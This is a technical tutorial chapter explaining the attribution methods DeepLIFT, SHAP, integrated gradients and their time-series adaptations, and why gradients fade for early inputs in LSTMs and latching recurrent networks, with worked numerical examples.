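Integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds of backward passes because it samples slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses only the two ends of that line. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) set out the standard form of the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The analyst runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much every unit differs between the two runs. One backward pass then divides the change in the class score among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the input cells.

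### Differences and multipliers

Write Δx for a unit's value on the actual input minus its value on the baseline. If a unit x feeds a unit y, the multiplier from x to y is

m(x, y) = (contribution of x to Δy) / Δx

A DeepLIFT multiplier corresponds to a derivative, except that it covers the whole change from the baseline instead of a very small one. The backward pass multiplies the multipliers along each path through the layers and sums over the paths, as backpropagation does with derivatives. A cell's score is its multiplier with respect to the class score times the cell's difference from the baseline. If the contributions to each unit add up to that unit's change, the cells' scores add up to the change in the output, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness.

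The paper gives the example of a small network with redundant inputs, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x1 + x2 rises to 1, then stays flat. A fault detector that needs a trace of the fault in only one of two readings, at second 20 or second 280, would behave this way. At (1, 1) both gradients are zero, and removing either reading alone doesn't change the output. DeepLIFT compares the input with a baseline. Between the baseline and the input, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each reading gets a score of 0.5.

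Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the raw class score, because probabilities distort the attributions of redundant inputs. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of x1 + x2. With x1 = 100 and x2 = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, and x1 gets an attribution of 0.5. If x2 is also 100, the probability is still 1, and each input gets only 0.25. A second sign of the same fault would therefore halve the attribution of the first. If the raw score is explained instead, x1 gets 100 in both cases.

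### The Linear, Rescale and RevealCancel rules

For a weighted sum, the Linear rule uses the weight as the multiplier. The constant term is the same in both runs, so it drops out and never receives credit. For a function of one input, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, the Rescale rule uses

multiplier = Δy / Δx

which is the slope of the straight line between the function's two values. Where Δx is almost zero, software substitutes the ordinary derivative.

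The Rescale rule also prevents sudden jumps in attribution. A ReLU with a constant term of −10 outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10. At an input of 10.01, its output is 0.01, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01. The Rescale rule assigns the input an attribution of 0.01.

The rule can still miss an input whose effect another input cancels. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the minimum of two inputs, for which integrated gradients also gives one input all the credit. A network can compute the minimum as

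min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0. Since x2 affects the output only through the ReLU, x2 gets a score of 0 and x1 gets the whole score of 1.

The RevealCancel rule separates the change inside the ReLU into a positive part Δ⁺ (here +1, from x1) and a negative part Δ⁻ (here −3, from x2). It then averages the effect of each part over the two orders in which they could arrive. With f for the ReLU and z' for the number inside it on the baseline,

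effect of Δ⁺ = ½·[f(z' + Δ⁺) − f(z')] + ½·[f(z' + Δ⁻ + Δ⁺) − f(z' + Δ⁻)]

and the effect of Δ⁻ has the same form with the two parts swapped. Adding +1 first raises the ReLU from 0 to 1, but adding it after −3 does nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. Adding −3 first does nothing, but adding it after +1 lowers the ReLU from 1 to 0, so its average effect is −0.5. These two effects cancel, which is why the Rescale rule missed them. Since the formula subtracts the ReLU, x1 ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x2 with 0.5.

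To test the rules, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters, into which they had inserted up to three copies each of two patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. For the output trained to detect sequences containing both patterns, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in the convolutional layers too made the scores noisier, probably because the input to a filter that does not fire is often noise, which the Rescale rule ignores.

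On handwritten digits, by contrast, using RevealCancel throughout the network worked best. The best rule therefore depends on the network and the data. The method's inventors ran these tests, none of which used time series.

### A backward pass with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinear function replaced by Δy/Δx. Multiplying the result by x − x' gives the scores.

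Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes along each route through the network and then averages the product over the line from baseline to input, whereas DeepLIFT averages each function's slope separately and then multiplies the averages. The results generally differ, though Ancona and colleagues found them close on several image classifiers. Sarpong and Commey advise treating the two as distinct methods except in restricted architectures with small differences between input and baseline.

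DeepLIFT's shortcut breaks implementation invariance, the guarantee that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but generally not for finite differences. In a chain of functions with one input each, finite differences multiply correctly because the intermediate differences cancel. But when a unit combines several inputs, the total change doesn't determine how much of it belongs to each input, and DeepLIFT's answer depends on which intermediate units the network contains.

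Two small networks are enough to show the effect:

A = ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They return the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), that output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores are:

| Network | DeepLIFT (Rescale), x1 | DeepLIFT (Rescale), x2 | Integrated gradients, x1 | Integrated gradients, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
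| B | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In network A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1. The first half of that rise has no effect on the output, so the Rescale rule halves the contributions of both readings. In network B, the −1 is inside the inner ReLU, so the rule reduces only the contribution of x1. Both pairs of DeepLIFT scores add up to 1, so both would pass a completeness check. An engineer who restructures a classifier to make it run faster, without changing its outputs, could therefore get a different heat map.

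### Gates, attention and other products

None of the three rules covers a product of two values that both differ from the baseline. LSTMs and transformers contain many such products. The LSTM equations in Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, have three at every time step, one for each gate. Self-attention has two, one to compute its weights and one to apply them. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to the language model BERT, notes that attention complicates the method for this reason. Shrikumar and colleagues thought DeepLIFT could be especially useful for recurrent networks, which use saturating functions, but left open how to apply it to them.

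In the switch model, f = tanh(5·x1)·x2 at (1, 1), the Rescale rule removes the saturation. The tanh rises by 0.9999 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier from x1 to the switch is 0.9999, whereas the gradient for x1 was 0.0009. The product still causes a problem. If the backward pass uses the product's ordinary gradient, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, and both readings score 0.9999. The total is about 2, twice the actual output, because each score is the full drop in output from removing that reading alone.

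Ancona and colleagues showed this failure of completeness using a similar function, ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2). They also found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and produced no meaningful results on an LSTM that classified film reviews.

An earlier description of DeepLIFT had included a rule for products. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues expand the change in a product of a and b, whose baseline values are a' and b', as

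Δ(a·b) = b'·Δa + a'·Δb + Δa·Δb

The first term belongs to a and the second to b, and the rule splits the third evenly. Each factor's multiplier is then the average of the other factor's actual and baseline values. The switch model now gives:

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 1.0008 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.139 | 0.861 | 1.000 |
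| DeepLIFT, ordinary gradient at the product | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 1.9998 |
| DeepLIFT, product split evenly | 0.49995 | 0.49995 | 0.9999 |

DeepLIFT's even split doesn't change when the switch is sharper. At a steepness of 50, DeepLIFT still gives the early reading half the credit, while integrated gradients gave it 1.4%. But the even split is a convention, and giving the whole third term to x2 would also satisfy completeness.

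An LSTM repeats the split at every time step, which can leave early readings with almost no credit. Suppose an early reading stores the value 1 in the memory, against 0 on the baseline, and later readings hold the forget gate at 1, against 0.5 on the baseline. At each update, the stored value's multiplier is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75, and the remaining quarter of the credit goes to whatever opened the gate. The early reading's share falls to 5.6% after 10 updates and to practically nothing after the 299 updates of a Twingo recording. The last three updates alone receive 58%, even though the output would be zero without the early reading.

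Using the ordinary gradient at each product preserves the early reading's score of 1, but the gates add another 0.5 per update, so after 299 updates the scores total 150.5 instead of 1. Integrated gradients does better. If the number inside the gate's sigmoid rises from 0 on the baseline to 10 on the input, the early reading keeps a score of about 0.72 after 10 updates and 0.37 after 299. These figures come from an invented memory, not a trained network. A gate that is equally open on the baseline and the input receives no credit, so the even split does no harm in that case.

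In their LSTM study, Ismail and colleagues used plain gradients to represent more complex methods, including DeepLIFT, citing the proof by Ancona and colleagues that DeepLIFT is a modified gradient. That proof covers only networks without multiplicative units, so a result about gradients in an LSTM does not automatically apply to DeepLIFT.

### What current software does

Captum supports only the Rescale rule. Its current code splits products of two varying signals evenly and applies the same idea to the matrix multiplications in attention. It breaks a softmax function call into exponentials, a sum and a division, each with its own rule. Captum cannot reach the gates inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM layers, so the backward pass uses ordinary derivatives there. For a built-in LSTM followed by a linear layer, DeepLIFT therefore reduces to the gradient times x − x', and the saturation problem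 returns. Captum's documentation points users to custom-built LSTMs, whose operations are accessible.

The product rules extend an older system that worked only on separate layers. Ismail and colleagues ran Captum's DeepLIFT on LSTMs and transformers for their 2020 benchmark, probably before these rules existed, so the current version might score differently.

PyHealth, a library for clinical models, applies the Rescale rule to elementwise activations and the ordinary gradient to everything else. Its code comments equate this fallback with the Linear rule, but the equivalence holds for weighted sums and not for products. On the switch model, this would give a total of about 2. It may also have contributed to DeepLIFT's poor results on attention models in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used PyHealth.

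RevealCancel is harder to find. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes an R package that offers it alongside Rescale. The inventors' DeepLIFT library also has it, but they tested that library with TensorFlow 1.7 and Keras 2.0, which are years out of date.

Checking the attribution total can expose an operation that the software mishandles. The tutorial *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, for the DNA-analysis library tangermeme, computes attributions for a protein-binding model whose output multiplies raw scores by their softmax probabilities. The software treated this operation as linear, and across 20 baselines the totals were off by 0.66 to 1.40. Once the user registered the operation as nonlinear, the error fell to about 0.0000001.

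The check can also raise a false alarm. For another output of the same model, Captum reported discrepancies of 2.3 to 3.8 even though its attributions matched tangermeme's. Captum had computed the totals after applying a custom correction for DNA letters, which breaks completeness.

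## The SHAP family

DeepLIFT's even split of a product is a convention, but there is an argument for it in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else is there. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, treats the parts of an input as the team and the model's output as the earnings. The name now covers a range of methods, some of which only run the model on altered inputs, while others use its gradients. On the switch model, these methods give the early reading very different scores.

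### The Shapley value

Call the parts of the input players, and let v(S) be the output when only the players in the set S are present. Adding player i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of this change depends on which players are already there, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the n players could arrive:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

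The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i.

The switch model, f = tanh(5·x1)·x2 at (1, 1), has two players and therefore two orders. With a baseline of (0, 0), an absent reading takes the value 0:

| Order | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
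|---|---|---|
| x1 arrives first | 0 | 0.9999 |
| x2 arrives first | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.49995 | 0.49995 |

Either reading alone yields zero, so whichever is added second gets credit for the whole output. A sharper switch doesn't change this, because the formula only uses points where the switch is fully on or fully off.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Three of them, completeness, dummy and additivity (linearity without the weights), are familiar from integrated gradients. The fourth, symmetry, requires that two players who add the same amount to every set receive the same score, which produces the even split here.

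### What Lundberg and Lee added

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, after other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models. They showed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per player present. They argued that only the Shapley value gives such a description three properties: local accuracy (in effect, completeness), missingness (an absent player scores zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a player's contribution to every set rises or stays the same, that player's score must not fall.

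They also told 52 people a story in which three men earn money based on their highest individual score, and asked how the men should split it. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, for which the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT or LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. This is evidence that people find SHAP's attributions plausible, but the study didn't test whether the attributions are faithful to the model.

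Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the uniqueness argument. A method that always adds the players in the same order also has all three properties. On the switch model, adding x1 first would give all the credit to x2 and none to x1. Shapley's symmetry axiom rules out such methods, so uniqueness depends on that axiom.

Their larger objection is that the Shapley value is unique only after someone has defined v(S). A trained classifier can't process a recording with holes in it, so the analyst has to fill the cells of the absent players with something. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, sorted 24 algorithms partly by how they do this:

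- Baseline removal fills the holes from one fixed reference input.
- Marginal removal fills them from other recordings, ignoring the cells that are present, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional removal averages only over values that are likely given the cells that are present.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, which is hard to calculate. Their approximations assume that the inputs are independent, which turns conditional removal into marginal removal. Also assuming that the model is linear reduces marginal removal to a single baseline, the average input. Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional removal agree only when the inputs are independent, and consecutive readings from one sensor are not independent.

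The choice affects faithfulness because conditional removal can assign importance to inputs that the model doesn't use. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Similarly, a Twingo classifier that used only the coolant temperature at second 121 would appear to use second 120 as well. Baseline and marginal removal give unused cells a score of zero, but they splice recordings together, and the results are unrealistic because real recordings are autocorrelated.

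### Methods that only query the model

Shapley value sampling draws random orders, adds the players one at a time and averages the changes in output. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, draws random sets of players and fits a linear model to the outputs. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Each set has the weight

weight(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match both exactly and so guarantees completeness. On the switch model, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 0.9999. The outputs for x1 alone and x2 alone are both zero, and the closest fit to both is 0.49995 each, the Shapley values again.

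Neither method uses derivatives, so saturated switches and fading gradients cannot distort the scores. But with many players, both methods can try only a small sample of the orders or sets, so two runs on the same recording give somewhat different scores.

### Methods that use gradients

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoided calculating a full integral for each baseline. Every draw picks a random baseline x' from the data and a random position α between 0 and 1, and takes one backward pass there:

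score(t, d) = average over draws of (x(t, d) − x'(t, d)) · g(t, d), with g taken at x' + α(x − x')

Expected gradients is meant to be fast enough to compute during training, where a penalty on the attributions can steer a model towards, say, relying on fewer inputs. In a benchmark on synthetic data with correlated features, none of it time series, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 scores, by at most 7%.

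GradientSHAP is the same calculation, sometimes with noise added to the input. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, describe it as a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and use it to explain day-ahead forecasts of wind power. It estimates the average of the Aumann–Shapley values, the cost-sharing rule behind integrated gradients, although they write that it calculates Shapley values. With the single baseline (0, 0) and no noise, its scores on the switch model converge to 0.139 for x1 and 0.861 for x2, not to 0.49995 each.

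Because the positions are random, the scores only approach those values as the number of draws grows. A single draw for x1 has a standard deviation of 0.154, which is larger than the score itself. Averaging five draws reduces the typical error to 0.07, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.015. Southam and colleagues complain that many studies using GradientSHAP do not report how many background samples they drew.

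Averaging over baselines also changes what the scores mean. Suppose half the sampled recordings come from cars that were already warm, giving a baseline of (1, 0). x1 does not change from that baseline, so it scores zero there. Its average score then falls to 0.069 with expected gradients and to 0.25 with Shapley values. The warm engine is still necessary, but it no longer distinguishes this recording from half of the sampled ones.

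*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a form of DeepSHAP that averages DeepLIFT scores over baselines drawn from the data, just as expected gradients averages integrated gradients. Lundberg and Lee originally proposed calculating Shapley values for each small component of a network, where they are easy to find, and passing them backwards with DeepLIFT's multipliers. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify the result as a biased estimate of the Shapley values for the whole network.

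Sundararajan and Najmi show where the bias comes from with the product x1·x2·x3, in which every input goes from 0 to 1. If the network first multiplies x1 by x2 and then multiplies by x3, DeepSHAP gives x3 half the credit and the other two a quarter each. The true Shapley values are a third each. In a recurrent network, this is a bias against earlier inputs. If ten readings are multiplied together in order of time, the earliest gets 1/512 of the credit instead of a tenth.

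| Method | Uses gradients | What it estimates | Scores on the switch model (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | no | Shapley values | 0.49995, 0.49995 |
| KernelSHAP | no | Shapley values | 0.49995, 0.49995 |
| DeepSHAP | modified backward pass | Shapley values, with bias | 0.49995, 0.49995 if the software splits products evenly |
| Expected gradients, GradientSHAP | yes | averaged integrated gradients | 0.139, 0.861 |

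### When the two kinds of score agree

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Shapley values and integrated gradients are related. Picture the readings as the sides of a square, with the baseline in one corner and the actual input in the opposite one. The Shapley value averages over the routes along the edges, where each reading jumps from absent to present in one go. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Cutting each reading into m small steps, treating every step as a player and adding up the Shapley values for each reading leads from one to the other:

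| Steps per reading | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley values) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.142 | 0.858 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.139 | 0.861 |

With a single baseline, the two methods agree if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, because there are no interactions to divide between inputs. They also agree on plain products such as x1·x2. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, extended this to products of the same function of each input, after rescaling each input to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at its actual value. Sums of such terms qualify too. The switch model fails the condition because one factor is steep and the other is not. If x2 also passed through the steep tanh, both methods would give each reading half of the attribution. Hama and colleagues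 call the interactions that qualify "still quite special", and a gate that multiplies a sigmoid of some readings by a different function of others generally won't qualify.

Opinions differ on which answer is better when Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the example of x1^100 × x2, with both inputs raised from 0 to 2. Shapley values split the output evenly, which the paper criticises as unsophisticated, while integrated gradients splits it 100 to 1 in favour of x1. This is the switch model in reverse. x1^100 stays a tiny fraction of its final value until almost the end of the diagonal, when x2 is already close to its full value, so x1 gets nearly all the credit.

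Shapley values have one clear advantage for a switch. Baseline Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi single out. It requires that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its score. Integrated gradients violates this requirement, which is why doubling the switch model's early reading from 1 to 2 halved that reading's score.

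### The cost of one player per cell

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of players. The 2,400 cells of the Twingo recording have 2 to the power of 2,400 subsets, a number with 723 digits. Sampling is feasible but slow, since each random order takes 2,401 queries. GradientSHAP scores all 2,400 cells with every backward pass, which is the main practical reason to use it even though its scores differ from Shapley values.

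*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) keeps single cells as players and reduces the sampling by following each random order with its reverse. If the model contains no interactions among three or more cells, one such pair gives the exact Shapley values, as it does for the switch model. The usual setting of 32 pairs would require about 154,000 queries for one Twingo recording. The paper's largest example is much smaller, with 24 hourly readings on 14 weather channels. TempShap also uses a different payoff, the accuracy of the forecast, so a high score means that a cell made the forecast more accurate, not higher.

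### Grouping cells over time

Most other adaptations to time series reduce the number of players. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extended KernelSHAP to recurrent networks, with either whole channels or whole time steps as players. The Twingo's 8 channels form only 256 sets, few enough to try them all, but channel scores contain no information about time. Its 300 time steps still form far too many sets to try.

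TimeSHAP therefore merges the distant past into one player. To find where the distant past ends, it cuts the series in two just before the last step, treats the older and newer parts as two players, and calculates their Shapley values from four queries. It then moves the cut back one step at a time until the older part's Shapley value is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Bento and colleagues tested this on a bank's model for detecting account takeovers. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence length fell from 138.5 events to 14. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%, and the relative variation between repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, but in many sequences an event 5 to 20 steps back also contributed a lot.

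The procedure would not merge away the switch model's early reading, because that reading's score of 0.49995 is far above the tolerance. But it could miss two early events whose effects cancel. If a fault trace at second 20 adds 0.3 to the score and a reading at second 100 subtracts 0.3, the older part scores about zero, and the search stops before separating them. TimeSHAP's version for individual cells singles out only those where an important time step meets an important channel. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, this reduces 600 cells to 13 players.

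WindowSHAP cuts the series into windows and treats each window as a player. Ten 30-second windows would cover the Twingo recording and give 1,024 possible sets of windows, or 2^80 if each channel has its own windows. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) describes a dynamic version that uses long windows where little happens and short ones around critical events.

More recent methods vary what goes into a group. GroupSegment-SHAP (2026) combines several channels over a stretch of time. ShaTS (2025) fixes its groups before the calculation. In a test on an industrial plant, it used one group for each of 44 sensors and actuators, so its running time stayed nearly constant as the recordings grew longer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments. It uses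 each segment's length to spread the segment's score over its time steps, which gives the heat map a value for each time step but leaves its resolution at one segment.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, measured how much time grouping saves. They forecast electricity demand from the previous week's hourly data, and treated each past day as one player and each additional variable, such as temperature, as another. Grouping alone made the explanations 136 to 143 times faster. Their own model, SHAPformer, also needs no replacement values, because its attention layers can skip an absent group. It has to learn this during training, so the technique can't explain a classifier already trained in the usual way.

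Besides being faster, grouping readings into windows can make credit easier to see when it would otherwise be spread across many readings. Suppose a classifier needs any one of 30 interchangeable coolant readings. If each reading is a separate player, it gets a thirtieth of the credit, which would barely show on a heat map, whereas a window containing all 30 gets the full amount.

Grouping time steps into a window hides detail inside it. Positive and negative contributions cancel, and if both readings of the switch model fall into the same window, the window scores 0.9999, which doesn't show that one reading controls the other. Grouping also changes how much credit a period gets. For the product x1·x2·x3, separate players get a third each, so the first two readings together receive two thirds, but they receive only half if they are merged into one window. Merging the distant past while keeping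 recent steps separate, as TimeSHAP does, can therefore shift credit towards the present without any change in the model.

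## How gradients fade between an early input and a late output

In a recurrent network, the derivative for an early reading passes back through every later update, and each update multiplies it by a factor. If most of these factors are below 1, the early reading's score will be close to zero. Ismail and colleagues called this vanishing saliency in their 2019 paper on LSTMs. A near-zero score can still be correct, because the reading's influence on the output may have faded too.

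### One factor for every update

Let h(t) be the hidden state after step t, and let S be the class score, which the network computes from the final state h(T). The reading x(t) affects S only by changing h(t), which changes h(t+1), and so on to the end. The chain rule therefore gives

gradient of S for x(t) = ∂S/∂h(T) · [∂h(T)/∂h(T−1) · … · ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t)] · ∂h(t)/∂x(t)

The square brackets contain T − t factors, which is 299 for the first second of a Twingo recording and 0 for the last. Each factor is a matrix because the hidden state is a vector. The product of these matrices can grow as well as shrink. If each update multiplied the gradient by 1.1, the gradient would be about 117 times as large after 50 updates. Integrated gradients averages gradients that each contain this product, and DeepLIFT has a corresponding product of multipliers.

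In an LSTM, the main route back to an early reading runs through the memory. With the gates held fixed, the derivative of the new memory with respect to the old one is simply the forget gate, so the product along this route is

f(T) · f(T−1) · … · f(t+1)

where f(t) is the forget gate at step t. Small differences in the gate have large effects over long distances:

| Forget gate at every step | Product after 50 updates | Product after 299 updates |
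|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.00000000000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ismail and colleagues also arrive at a product governed by the forget gate, but theirs shrinks faster. They first drop the routes by which the hidden state influences later gates, arguing that these vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. The factor that remains for each update is

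o(t) · (1 − tanh²c(t)) · f(t)

where o(t) is the output gate and c(t) the memory. This overstates the fading. The memory passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate or the tanh, so along this route those two terms should not multiply the gradient again at every update. With an output gate of 0.5 and a memory of 1, their factor is 0.21 even when the forget gate is fully open, which would shrink the gradient to about 10^−34 after 50 updates. The product along the memory itself would still be 1.

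### Decaying memories and latched memories

Suppose the forget gate is 0.9 throughout and the network adds an early reading of 1 to its memory. After 50 updates, about 0.005 of it is left. Removing the reading would change the final memory by about 0.005, and the gradient is the same, so the low score correctly reflects the reading's small effect.

A network can also store an event in a way that doesn't decay. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, studied a single unit that feeds its output back into itself:

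a(t) = w · tanh(a(t−1)) + input(t)

If w is above 1, the unit has two stable resting values, one positive and one negative. It can latch one bit of information, because a strong input can push it from one value to the other and it then stays there through any amount of weak noise.

With w = 2, for example, the output tanh(a) settles at either −0.96 or 0.96. Suppose it starts at −0.96 and a fault trace at the first step supplies an input of 3. The output changes sign, and 50 updates later it is 0.96. Without the trace it would still be −0.96. The early input therefore determines the sign of the final output, but the gradient of that output with respect to the input is about 10^−39.

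The gradient is so small because tanh is nearly flat at the resting values. Each update there multiplies the gradient by w(1 − tanh²a), which is 0.17 for w = 2. A larger w makes the stored bit harder to erase, but it also makes the gradient fade faster:

| Weight w | Resting output | Largest steady opposing input the unit withstands | Gradient factor per update | Product after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
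| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 4 × 10^−11 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 10^−39 |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 2 × 10^−76 |

Bengio and colleagues proved that this trade-off extends beyond a single unit to systems whose next state is the sum of an input and a differentiable function of the current state. To store a bit, such a system keeps its state near an attractor, a set of states that the system maps onto itself and towards which nearby states move. They assume the attractor is hyperbolic, meaning that at every point in it, all eigenvalues of the derivative matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

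The state can be in one of two regions around such an attractor. In the outer region, an update can push neighbouring states apart, so a small disturbance can grow exponentially and carry the state to a different attractor, which erases the bit. In the inner region, updates pull neighbouring states together, so disturbances die out. Bengio and colleagues call a system in the inner region "robustly latched" and prove that the derivative of its current state with respect to an early state goes to zero over time.

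The updates that remove noise also remove the effect of a slight change in an early input, because both are small disturbances. The gradient measures only the effect of slight changes, so it contains no information about a large change that would move the state to the other attractor.

Bengio and colleagues studied training, but their result also applies to attribution because both involve the same product of derivatives. The result also means that many recurrent networks never learn to use early inputs. In their experiments, a single unit had to latch the information in its first three inputs, and training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, again traces the difficulty to this product of derivative matrices. When an early reading gets a low score, the network may have latched it or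 may never have learned to use it, and the gradient alone can't distinguish these cases.

An LSTM can store information without an attractor. If its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0, the memory stays unchanged, the closed input gate keeps out noise, and the gradient along the memory remains 1. The theorem does not cover this kind of storage. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained LSTM stores an event this way or latches it through its feedback connections.

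If the early input is 0 in the baseline and everything else is the same, the latch's output differs from the baseline output by 1.92. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Shapley values, which compare end points, both assign all of this difference to the early input. Exact integrated gradients does too, but software that averages 50 evenly spaced gradients would almost certainly miss it, because the output jumps from −0.96 to 0.96 within about a quadrillionth of the line from baseline to input and is flat elsewhere. The scores would add up to roughly zero instead of 1.92, so in this case the completeness check would reveal the error.

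### The planted box

Ismail and colleagues tested trained LSTMs for vanishing saliency by planting an informative signal at a known place in the input. Each artificial series had 100 time steps and 100 channels of random noise. In one rectangular box of time steps and channels, they added 1 to every reading for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The box covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30, depending on the dataset. They trained several networks on each dataset and calculated saliency maps from plain gradients.

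They scored each map by its overlap with the data (a weighted Jaccard similarity), where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match:

| Network | Early box: accuracy, overlap | Middle box: accuracy, overlap | Late box: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
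| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The LSTM's accuracy on the early box was 53.4%, barely better than guessing between two classes. It had not learned the early signal, so a saliency map that leaves the early box blank describes the model correctly, even though this looks like the clearest case of vanishing saliency.

The middle box is a fair test of attribution because everything outside it is noise, so an LSTM that classifies 98.6% of the series correctly must be using the box. The overlap between the LSTM's gradient attribution and the box was still 0.000.

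That number is less damning than it looks, because of how Ismail and colleagues defined the overlap:

overlap = Σ min(|x|, s) / Σ max(|x|, s)

Here s is a cell's saliency, |x| is the absolute value of its reading, and the sums run over all cells. The formula compares the map with the readings, including the noise, rather than with the outline of the box. If the box filled a tenth of the grid, a perfect map, with 1 inside the box and 0 outside, would score only about 0.09. The formula also gives faint maps low scores. A map that marked exactly the right cells with a saliency of 0.001 each would score 0.000 after rounding.

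Distance from the output can't explain all the low scores either. Ismail and colleagues also tested an LSTM with max pooling, which takes the largest value of each hidden unit over all time steps. This gives every step a short route to the output. This model classified the late box perfectly, but its overlap was 0.002, lower than the plain LSTM's 0.019.

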